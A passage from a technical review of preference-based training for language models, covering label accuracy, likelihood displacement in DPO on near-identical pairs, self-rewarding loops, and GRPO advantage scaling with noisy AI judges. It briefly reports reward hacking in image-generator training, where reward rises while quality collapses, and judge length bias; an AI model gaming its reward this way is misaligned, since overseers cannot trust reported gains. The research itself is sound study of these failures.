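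The labels were right for 92% of pairs built around a real user's like or dislike, and for 83% of fully synthetic pairs. Both figures are well above the 54% to 74% that Yang and colleagues measured for labels assigned by prompt in RLCD, although the tasks and standards differ. By the $(2a-1)^2$ rule, each pair based on user behaviour carries about 1.6 times as much signal as a synthetic one. Xu and colleagues appear to have checked only about 100 pairs of each kind, so the nine-point difference has a standard error of nearly five points, and the true advantage could be much smaller.

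Correct labels can still favour longer responses. In all 64 pairs built from liked answers, the preferred response was longer, with an average length of 650 against 400, probably because removing a strength from a good answer usually means removing text. The preferred response was longer in 12 of the pairs built from disliked answers and shorter in 21, and it was longer in 69 of 100 synthetic pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore balance the lengths when they sample pairs for training.

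Rewriting can also leave traces of the rewriter's style. If every edit repaired an answer, the preferred response would always be the rewritten one, and a model could learn to recognize that style instead of the repair. Repairing some answers and spoiling others puts rewritten text among both the preferred and the rejected responses, which should make style a less reliable cue. The final check by an AI judge catches edits that failed, but it may also favour pairs that match the judge's biases.

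Xu and colleagues also use ties to train their reward model to give similar scores to two responses that experts consider equal. They report that this improves its accuracy on medical correctness by 1 to 2 percentage points. In a test on helpfulness, adding 500 ties to a training set with 3,500 multi-turn pairs raised accuracy on multi-turn conversations from 76.7% to 79.6%, but adding 1,000 lowered it to 74.6% and adding 2,300 lowered it to 75.1%. They conclude that too many ties dilute the signal from pairs with a clear winner, and recommend three or four such pairs for every tie.

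## What happens when a model trains on pairs that are nearly the same

Xu and colleagues could use ties because they were training a reward model, which can learn that two responses deserve the same score. DPO trains the policy itself and treats one response in every pair as better. However alike the two are, it raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, and sometimes makes both less probable.

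### What cancels in the DPO gradient

Let $m$ again be the policy's margin in favour of the chosen response. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, and the difference in brackets sets the direction of the update. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one can follow the subtraction token by token. Take this invented pair, and treat each word as one token:

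- Chosen: "Mixing them is unsafe because it releases chlorine gas."
- Rejected: "Mixing them is safe because it releases chlorine gas."

The first three words are the same in both responses and follow the same text, so their gradients cancel exactly. At the fourth word, the update raises the score of "unsafe" and lowers the score of "safe" by the same amount. The remaining words are the same but follow different text, so their gradients cancel only in part.

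That partial cancellation can lower the probability of the chosen response. The push on a word's score is proportional to one minus the word's current probability. Suppose the model gives "chlorine" a probability of 95% in the chosen sentence and 80% in the rejected one, where it fits less well. DPO pushes "chlorine" up with strength 0.05 in the first and down with strength 0.20 in the second. If the model's internal state is nearly the same at both points, the two pushes act on nearly the same parameters, and "chlorine" becomes less probable in both sentences. Over a long shared ending, such losses can outweigh the gain on "unsafe".

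The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so it doesn't prevent the chosen response from losing probability. For example, the loss falls if a policy halves the chosen response's probability and cuts the rejected response's to a hundredth of what it was. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the chosen response can lose probability when the two responses are similar. In its experiment, the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that observed it.

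### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a fix called DPO-Positive in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes it as adding a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. This drop in probability is worst for pairs that differ by very few tokens, such as "2+2=4" and "2+2=5". To expose it, Pal and colleagues built versions of three datasets with many such pairs: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and MetaMath (maths problems).

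The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, adopted DPO-Positive for this reason. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) mentions evidence that DPO-Positive outperforms ordinary DPO, particularly on pairs with small edit distances.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability is close to zero, and that the rejected responses still dominate training. How soon the penalty matters must also depend on its weight, but the second objection holds at any weight because the penalty protects only the chosen response. If the rejected response loses probability and the chosen one keeps its own, the lost probability has to go to other text, which may be worse than either.

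*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead proposes making smaller updates on uncertain pairs. According to the paper, DPO makes large updates when the policy favours the chosen response less than the reference model does, or when both responses have low probability, and very similar pairs can meet either condition. Like other losses that weight pairs by reliability, the method needs a measure of uncertainty that doesn't share the judge's biases.

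### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during training. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in different words. The paper shows that the probability can instead move to responses with the opposite meaning.

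An invented example with three words shows how. Suppose the model represents "Yes", "No" and "Never" as points on a single scale from affirmative to negative. Its internal state is one number, and changing that number changes each word's score in proportion to the word's position on the scale. Training prefers "No" to "Never". Since "Never" lies further in the negative direction, the only way to widen the margin is to move the state towards "Yes". After a move of 2 units, the probabilities are:

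| Word | Position on the scale | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 5% | 75% |
| No | 1 | 90% | 25% |
| Never | 1.5 | 5% | 0.5% |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now 49 times as probable as "Never", up from 18 times, but the model will usually answer "Yes".

Real models have thousands of dimensions and can also adjust each word's own vector, so they aren't forced into this, but the theorem that Razin and colleagues prove has the same form. Let $W_z$ be the vector that the model uses to score token $z$. When a model trains to prefer token $y_w$ to $y_l$, any other token $z$ gains log-probability in proportion to $\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$, plus an amount that is the same for all other tokens. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ are similar, what they share cancels in the difference, and the remaining direction may have little to do with why one was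 better.

They tested this by training three models with DPO on a single prompt at a time, each with a one-token answer. The prompts were statements, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, so it started with a high probability. The table gives averages over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
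|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

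When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability lost by the preferred answer went mostly to other spellings of it, such as one with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of that probability went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Earlier papers had attributed this displacement to limited model capacity, the initial fine-tuning, or having many training examples or output tokens. These runs used one training example and one output token, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning.

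### Similar wording and similar representations

For longer responses, the theory adds a second kind of similarity, between the model's hidden states. These are the vectors it computes at each position in order to predict the next token. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over each response, giving $H_w$ for the chosen one and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and define a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

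$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on five sets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The chosen responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring set and lost the most in the highest-scoring one, and the sets in between followed the predicted order. The researchers repeated the test with edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as the cause. Edit distance did not predict displacement, and chosen responses gained probability at almost every level.

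That doesn't refute Pal and colleagues, because the pairs in UltraFeedback are separately written answers, and even the closest of them probably differ far more than "2+2=4" and "2+2=5". But on ordinary data, counting changed words is evidently a poor way to find the harmful pairs.

The CHES score depends on length as well as similarity. An exact copy scores zero, while a rejected response much longer than the chosen one often scores well above zero, because the score adds up each response's hidden states and these nearly all point in broadly the same direction. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, so for filtering they used a version that averages the hidden states instead.

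*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step that made the chosen response more probable also raised the probability of responses with a similar meaning, and barely affected an unrelated one. A step that makes the rejected response less probable presumably also lowers the probability of similar responses, including the chosen one if the two are close enough.

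### Training on two refusals

Razin and colleagues' main experiment closely resembles ordinary RLAIF on harmlessness. They had two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. The training was meant only to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training.

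Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, and the model lost much of its tendency to refuse. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of harmful answers. Close pairs can therefore do worse than waste labels. If they only wasted labels, random labels on two equally good refusals would have left the refusal rate roughly unchanged.

Razin and colleagues removed the problem and raised the refusal rate by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, as Maiya and colleagues did in training characters, also prevented the drop but improved refusals less. The pairs that survived the filter tended to have one refusal and one harmful answer. The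 judge had already classified each response as one or the other, so a simpler filter could discard every pair whose responses were classified the same way.

A loss that recognizes ties would address the same problem. Under GDPO, a label of 0.5 has no effect on the policy, so a pair of equal refusals wouldn't change it if the judge reported a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) introduces versions of DPO that assign a probability to a tie as well as to each response winning. In its translation experiments, models trained with ordinary DPO only on clear pairs often gave one of two translations known to be equally good more than an 80% probability of being preferred. Adding tied pairs to the training data made the models less confident, even on pairs with a clear winner.

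Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement usually does this much damage. DPO has improved many chat models, so the displaced probability must often go to acceptable text. Harmful displacement is easier to detect in refusals than in general conversation, where it's harder to tell which responses became more likely and whether they were worse.

### When a small difference helps

Huang and Goyal found that DPO did slightly better when they chose pairs with a small surface distance relative to the reward margin. This doesn't contradict the findings above, partly because choosing similar responses helped little without a margin. Two refusals have almost no margin on harmlessness, so even a perfect judge couldn't have given those pairs a useful label.

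The effect also depends on the training method. "Mixing them is safe" and "Mixing them is unsafe" make an excellent pair for training a reward model, which only has to score the two sentences differently. A reward model doesn't write text, so lowering both scores can't make a third answer more likely. DPO trains the model that writes the text, so with the same pair it can lower the probability of both sentences and make a third answer more likely, especially when the words that differ are followed by a long identical ending.

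Responses with similar wording also don't necessarily produce similar hidden states. The words "safe" and "unsafe" may put the model in different states, while two refusals with few words in common may put it in nearly the same one. Edit distance, which Huang and Goyal used, did not predict displacement. Huang and Goyal also measured a different outcome, win rate. A policy can win more often while its chosen responses become less probable, if the responses that replace them are as good.

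A small margin can also mean different things. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes β-DPO, a 2024 method whose developers found that low-gap pairs benefit from a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. β-DPO calculates the gap from the policy's own margin, which is small for any pair the policy hasn't yet learned, including pairs with a clear winner. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models should train harder on near-ties.

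A correction of a few words could be safer to use without a preference loss. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) has an editor replace the faulty part of a response, then trains the model to write the replacement from the point where the error began. This training directly raises the probability of the corrected words and includes no penalty on the original ones. The paper also gives a DPO version but leaves the comparison to future work. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the close pairs but uses them to test small changes to the model's parameters. A change counts as good if it makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, so a change that lowers both would not count.

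### Self-rewarding over several rounds

Near-identical pairs can become more common when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them itself, forms preference pairs from the scores and trains on them with DPO. The resulting model then writes and scores the responses for the next round. The goal is to improve both the model's responses and its scoring.

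In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the pairs over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and Llama's internal representations of the two responses became more alike. Wang and colleagues conclude that the chosen and rejected responses improve together until there is too little contrast left to learn from.

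Their method restores the contrast by taking responses from different stages of training. Each round has two phases, with a DPO run in each:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. Its own best response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a provisional next model.
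2. The provisional model writes seven more responses, which the current model scores. If the best of these beats the chosen response, it takes its place. The rejected response stays the same. DPO then starts again from the current model with the upgraded pairs, and the result is the model for the next round.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method trains the model twice, so they compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested a version with only the first phase. Each cell shows the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the length-corrected win rate. The initial model scored 6.0% and 8.7%.

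| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | First phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% / 13.3% | 11.6% / 14.4% | 19.1% / 20.5% |
| 2 | 15.7% / 17.0% | 19.7% / 21.0% | 29.4% / 27.9% |
| 3 | 17.1% / 17.5% | 27.2% / 24.8% | not run |
| 4 | 19.7% / 19.9% | 29.1% / 25.7% | not run |

The headline result, before correcting for length, is 29.44% against 19.69%. The first phase alone reached 29.06%, so nearly all of that gain came from allowing old responses as the rejected ones. After correcting for length, the first phase accounts for about 5.8 points of the 8-point gain. The provisional model may help mainly by reducing the number of rounds needed.

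The gain depends heavily on the model. The uncorrected win rate of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 18.1% with ordinary self-rewarding to 35.9%, but that of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 32.9% to 33.7%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the uncorrected rate rose from 3.4% to 8.2%, but the corrected rate stayed at 3.4%.

Something other than contrast may also have helped. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of fourteen instead of seven, and picking from a larger pool widens the score gap even without an older model. A fairer comparison would draw all fourteen from the current model. Old and new responses may also differ in style, and DPO would amplify that difference. The average answer grew from 1,324 characters to 1,882 with ordinary self-rewarding and 2,063 with the new method.

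### Did convergence cause the slowdown?

Wang and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's representations of the two responses, then

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

One argument is that as the representations of the two responses converge, the direction term in the DPO gradient shrinks, so the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

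The theorem is weaker than that because the constant $C$ depends on the pair. The proof shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but not that it stays bounded as the responses get closer, so the right side need not go to zero. The proof also assumes a one-to-one match between texts and points in a continuous space, then uses the change-of-variables formula for smooth densities. Texts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the formula doesn't directly apply. The evidence for convergence is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors and can rise while the distance between them stays large.

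A model can also learn from small gradients. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale their steps, so shrinking all the gradients uniformly slows learning less than their size suggests. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, pairs with similar representations changed the models a great deal, but in the wrong direction. In Wang and colleagues' own runs, the gains from self-rewarding slowed after the second round, but the win rate was still rising in the fourth.

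The ninefold drop may have occurred because the responses converged in quality. Wang and colleagues note that an improved model's responses score consistently high, so the scores may instead have bunched near the top of the scale. The model may also have become worse at picking its best and worst responses, which would shrink the gap even if the seven candidates still varied as much as before. The spread of GPT-4o-mini's scores over all seven candidates would help distinguish these explanations.

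Some evidence supports the third explanation. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, a separate judge model, ordinary self-rewarding reached 28.9%, almost as high as their method with self-judging. Their method still did better when it also used Auto-J, at 35.4%. But after correcting for length, the two final models scored almost the same, 19.6% and 19.9%, even though their method had reached 26.6% one round earlier.

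Some convergence is simply a result of success. In DPO's exact solution, a response's probability is multiplied by an amount that depends on its reward, and each new round applies this again to the latest model. Suppose a question has right and wrong answers, the model starts out right half the time, and each round triples the odds of a right answer. This invented example gives:

| Rounds completed | Chance that an answer is right | Chance that two answers differ in correctness | Chance that seven answers include both kinds |
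|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 1 | 75% | 38% | 87% |
| 2 | 90% | 18% | 52% |
| 3 | 96% | 7% | 22% |

After three rounds, most pairs on this question are ties because the model has nearly mastered it. Seven answers from the initial model would almost always include a wrong one, so adding old responses restores the contrast. But those responses mostly teach the model to avoid mistakes it now makes 4% of the time. Harder questions might be a better use of the same computation.

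Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to a loss of diversity, which Kirk and colleagues, among others, documented in 2023 in models trained with reinforcement learning. This differs from mastering a question, because a model can settle on one way of answering, even a mediocre one, and produce similar samples while it still has plenty of room to improve.

### Consistency and diversity as remedies

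*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines the labels themselves. There are two ways to get a ranking of two responses from a model trained with DPO: ask it which is better, or compare its DPO scores for them. In self-rewarding runs with Mistral 7B, the two rankings disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance. They disagreed about half the time even on pairs the model had just trained on.

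Self-rewarding also did poorly in these runs. When training started from Mistral 7B Instruct, the win rate rose over three rounds from 26.1% to 27.2% and then 28.4%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 26.7% to 24.8% and then 24.0%. The average answer grew from 1,549 characters before training to 2,871 after it, so the later gains in win rate probably came from longer answers. As a judge, the model was right on only about 60% of the pairs it could rank in RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, and the version that started from the plain Mistral 7B model was right on about 50%.

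Their remedy, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), uses a pair for DPO only if both rankings agree on the winner. An extra loss pulls the two rankings together whenever one of them is more than 70% confident. The judge's ranking is an average over two prompts and both response orders, and in later rounds a penalty on length offsets its preference for longer answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

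| Starting model and method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, self-rewarding | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B, external reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B, SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, self-rewarding | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SCIR | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% |

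SCIR draws two of the model's four responses at random instead of taking the best and worst. Its gains therefore didn't require a deliberately widened gap, though the agreement rule may have removed many close pairs. No single part of the method explains the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last Mistral 7B round, the model still reached 22.7% without the extra loss and 22.4% without the agreement rule.

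Agreement between two rankings from one model is weak evidence that a label is correct, because both rankings may have the same bias, and it is weaker still once training has pushed them to agree. The loss also rewards confidence, so it could turn a real tie into a firm preference. But measured against RewardBench, labels were more accurate on the pairs where SCIR's two rankings agreed than on the pairs where self-rewarding's did. Since RewardBench is a check from outside the model, this suggests that the labels did improve.

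CREAM, a 2024 method that Zhou and colleagues describe briefly, applies the same idea across rounds by encouraging the DPO scores from different rounds to agree. It would also miss a bias that stays the same from round to round, because such a bias doesn't make the scores disagree.

Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) focuses on the responses instead. It trains the model to prefer unusual good responses over common poor ones, so training rewards variety. This could keep later rounds from producing near-copies. Variety alone would only make responses differ more on the surface, so the method still depends on a judge that can tell which unusual responses are good.

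## When judge scores are used directly as rewards

Self-rewarding models still train on stored preference pairs, but training can also use the judge's scores directly. The policy generates new responses, the judge scores them, and the policy updates immediately. Two equally good responses can then get the same score, so the judge doesn't have to prefer one. The harm from a near-tie depends on how the training algorithm treats a small difference in scores.

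### Direct-RLAIF

Lee and colleagues tested an early version of this, called direct-RLAIF. Their judge rates one response at a time from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the single number that the judge would write, they read off the probability it gives to each number and compute the weighted average

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another response 70% and 30%. Their scores are 7.4 and 7.3, although the judge would most likely write 7 for both.

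Direct-RLAIF uses the judge's scores as rewards. This avoids a problem with reward models, which are trained on the initial policy's responses and go out of date as the policy changes. With PaLM 2 XS as judge, people preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries to the supervised baseline's 74% of the time. Ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size beat the baseline 68% of the time, and people preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries to ordinary RLAIF's 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, direct-RLAIF beat its starting model 66% of the time, even though that model was also the judge.

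Lee and colleagues credit the fresh scores and the direct use of the judge. Another possible reason is that scoring one response at a time avoids position bias, which was strong when PaLM 2 XS compared pairs. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### How a tenth of a point becomes a strong push

Lee and colleagues used a second model to estimate what score to expect on each prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method from 2024, doesn't need one. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

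$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, with a push proportional to the advantage. These two invented groups show the effect of the division:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, 7.0, 7.1, 7.0 | 7.025 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58 |
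| 2, 5, 7, 9 | 5.75 | 2.59 | −1.45, −0.29, 0.48, 1.26 |

The response that won by a tenth of a point is reinforced more strongly than the one that scored 9 in a group with real differences. Its normalized score is 1.73, and would be the same if it had scored 10 and the others 1. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give the two responses 0.075 and 3.25, so the one that scored 9 would be reinforced about 43 times as strongly.

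Yagubyan found that a judge's score for a single response varied by about 0.6 points from run to run, so a gap of 0.1 could easily be noise. In a GRPO group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that only the sign of the score difference is kept. The pair then works like one with a hard label.

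Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the problem an "illusory advantage". They show that the gradient contains a factor of one over the spread of the scores, and conclude that near-identical scores produce disproportionately large updates. However, the gaps between scores shrink along with the spread, so updates stay at full strength however small the differences are, rather than growing without limit.

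*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) frames the same problem as a ratio of signal to noise. It calculates how often a noisy judge gives the right sign to the advantage of a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean. With independent normal errors and a group of eight, the sign is right 86% of the time when the judge's error is as large as the spread in quality, 70% when it is twice as large and 58% when it is five times as large. Dividing the advantages by the spread of the group's scores doesn't change their signs, but it gives unreliable groups as much influence as reliable ones.

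### Dropping groups and leaving out the division

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare two common changes to GRPO. DAPO discards groups whose rewards have no spread, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread. Their proof covers right-or-wrong rewards, where a group has no spread if its answers are all right or all wrong.

Discarding groups whose scores are all equal does little about near-ties in an AI judge's scores, because a group that scored 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.0 has some spread and stays in. Groups with equal scores already have zero advantages, so removing them mainly makes room for more useful ones.

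Right-or-wrong rewards also limit the damage from dividing by the spread, because the spread is never tiny unless it is zero. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 if one answer differs from the rest and 0.5 if they split evenly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, contrasts this with a reward equal to the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one of 40 people named the item and the other recommendations in the group scored zero, it gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it.

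One training run with this fractional reward diverged after about 850 steps. The paper treats that as a worst case because another model trained normally once the method also controlled for length, and dividing by each group's spread even helped. Dividing by the whole batch's spread instead, which keeps small gaps small, also prevented the divergence.

The closest evidence for AI-judged text comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which left out the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. Leaving it out improved both quality and variety on open-ended text scored by a reward model, but made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

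Other results come from tasks with checkable answers, and they are mixed:

- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, found that it kept wrong answers to maths problems shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes a length term, so the division may not be responsible.
- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, found that leaving out the division made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered, and made little difference when they were spread out.
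- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.
- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found differences no larger than those between random seeds when it trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school maths for 80 steps.
- *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events and scored its probabilities against what happened. Dividing made the probabilities too extreme without significantly changing how often the top forecast was right.

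A program that checks maths answers makes few mistakes, so the maths and puzzle experiments mostly show how dividing changes the balance between easy and hard questions. They provide little evidence about noise from a judge. The forecasting result is more relevant because its rewards are graded, but those rewards also come from real outcomes rather than a judge.

### An accurate judge that barely separates responses

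Leaving out the division has a cost, because small gaps then teach slowly even when they are real. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for reward models in general. What matters is the reward variance, which for one prompt is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two random responses from the policy:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

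If the variance of the rewards is low, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time. As the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Ranking every response correctly doesn't prevent this, because the variance depends on how far apart the rewards are.

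To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together, with a variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63.

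Accuracy still mattered. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance alone and at 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall.

These runs used RLOO, a method that compares each response's score with the mean score of the others but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. If all the score gaps for a prompt shrank by the same factor, dividing would completely undo the shrinkage. This helps when an accurate judge uses a narrow part of its scale, but does harm when the responses really are equally good. The spread is small in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to tell them apart.

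Scoring the same responses several times would show how much of the spread in scores is random. One could then add a constant of about that size to the denominator. With a constant of 0.6, the advantage of the response that scored 7.1 falls from 1.73 to 0.12, while the advantage of the response that scored 9 falls only from 1.26 to 1.02. This example is a calculation rather than a test of the remedy, which would not correct a steady bias such as a preference for length.

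### Pairwise win rates for images

Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. It trains an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on groups of eight images. A judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. GRPO then standardizes these win rates as it would scores.

Training directly on scores had produced clear signs of reward hacking, where the reward rises while quality falls. With one reward model, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, they drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Pref-GRPO avoided both. The table gives scores on two tests of whether images match their prompts:

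| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores, converted into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| The same, with 10% of outcomes flipped at random | 67.92 | 70.12 |

Converting the scores into win rates gained only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, although it greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. Most of the measured gain, another 5.1 points, came from switching to a different judge that compares images in pairs. The random flips test the method against noise but not against a consistent bias.

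Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the larger spread of win rates. But GRPO also divides by that spread, so a larger spread alone can't change the advantages. Four responses in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best gets an advantage of 1.34 regardless of its margin. In the group that scored 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.0, if equal scores count as a win for neither response, the third has a win rate of 1 and the others have 0, so its advantage is again 1.73.

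Win rates also can't show whether the policy is improving. Gao and colleagues note that the win rates in a group always add up to the same total, because each win is another response's loss. A trainer needs a separate measure of progress.

The extra comparisons were practical in this setting. Computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of sixteen. All of these results concern images, and long texts may be harder to compare.

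### Tournaments for open-ended tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, extended comparisons to text tasks, including travel planning and research reports that require a model to use search tools. In an example group from training, an AI judge's scores for one response varied about as much between repeated runs as scores varied between responses. The variation between responses already includes the judge's noise, so when the two are about equal, little of the spread between responses reflects quality.

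ArenaRL ranks the responses in a knockout tournament. The policy writes one response without randomness, and the judge compares every other response with that one to produce a provisional ranking. This ranking determines the initial pairings, so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. The judge sees each pair it compares in both orders, and ArenaRL converts the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards. With groups of eight, the tournament took 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and performed almost as well on travel planning (32.5% against 32.9%).

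The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, with the larger Qwen3-Max as judge. The first two rows of the table give win rates against reference answers from stronger models, and the last gives an average score on writing benchmarks:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with single scores | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
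| Writing | 72.17 | 73.60 | 80.30 |

The gains are large, but the comparison favours ArenaRL. Its judge was given the reasoning and tool use behind each answer, while GRPO's judge was given only the answer. On research reports, the win rates count only valid answers, and GRPO's policy produced one for 17% of the 100 test prompts, compared with 99% for ArenaRL's. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two evaluators on the travel and research tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI evaluations agreed with people 73.9% of the time, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned the judge's preferences.

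The writing result is the most relevant to ordinary AI-judged text, since it involves no tools. It still doesn't show whether the ranking or the side-by-side judging caused the difference, because no run converted GRPO's scores into ranks. Ranks, like win rates, also give a group of near-ties as much weight in training as any other group.

### Rewarding variety

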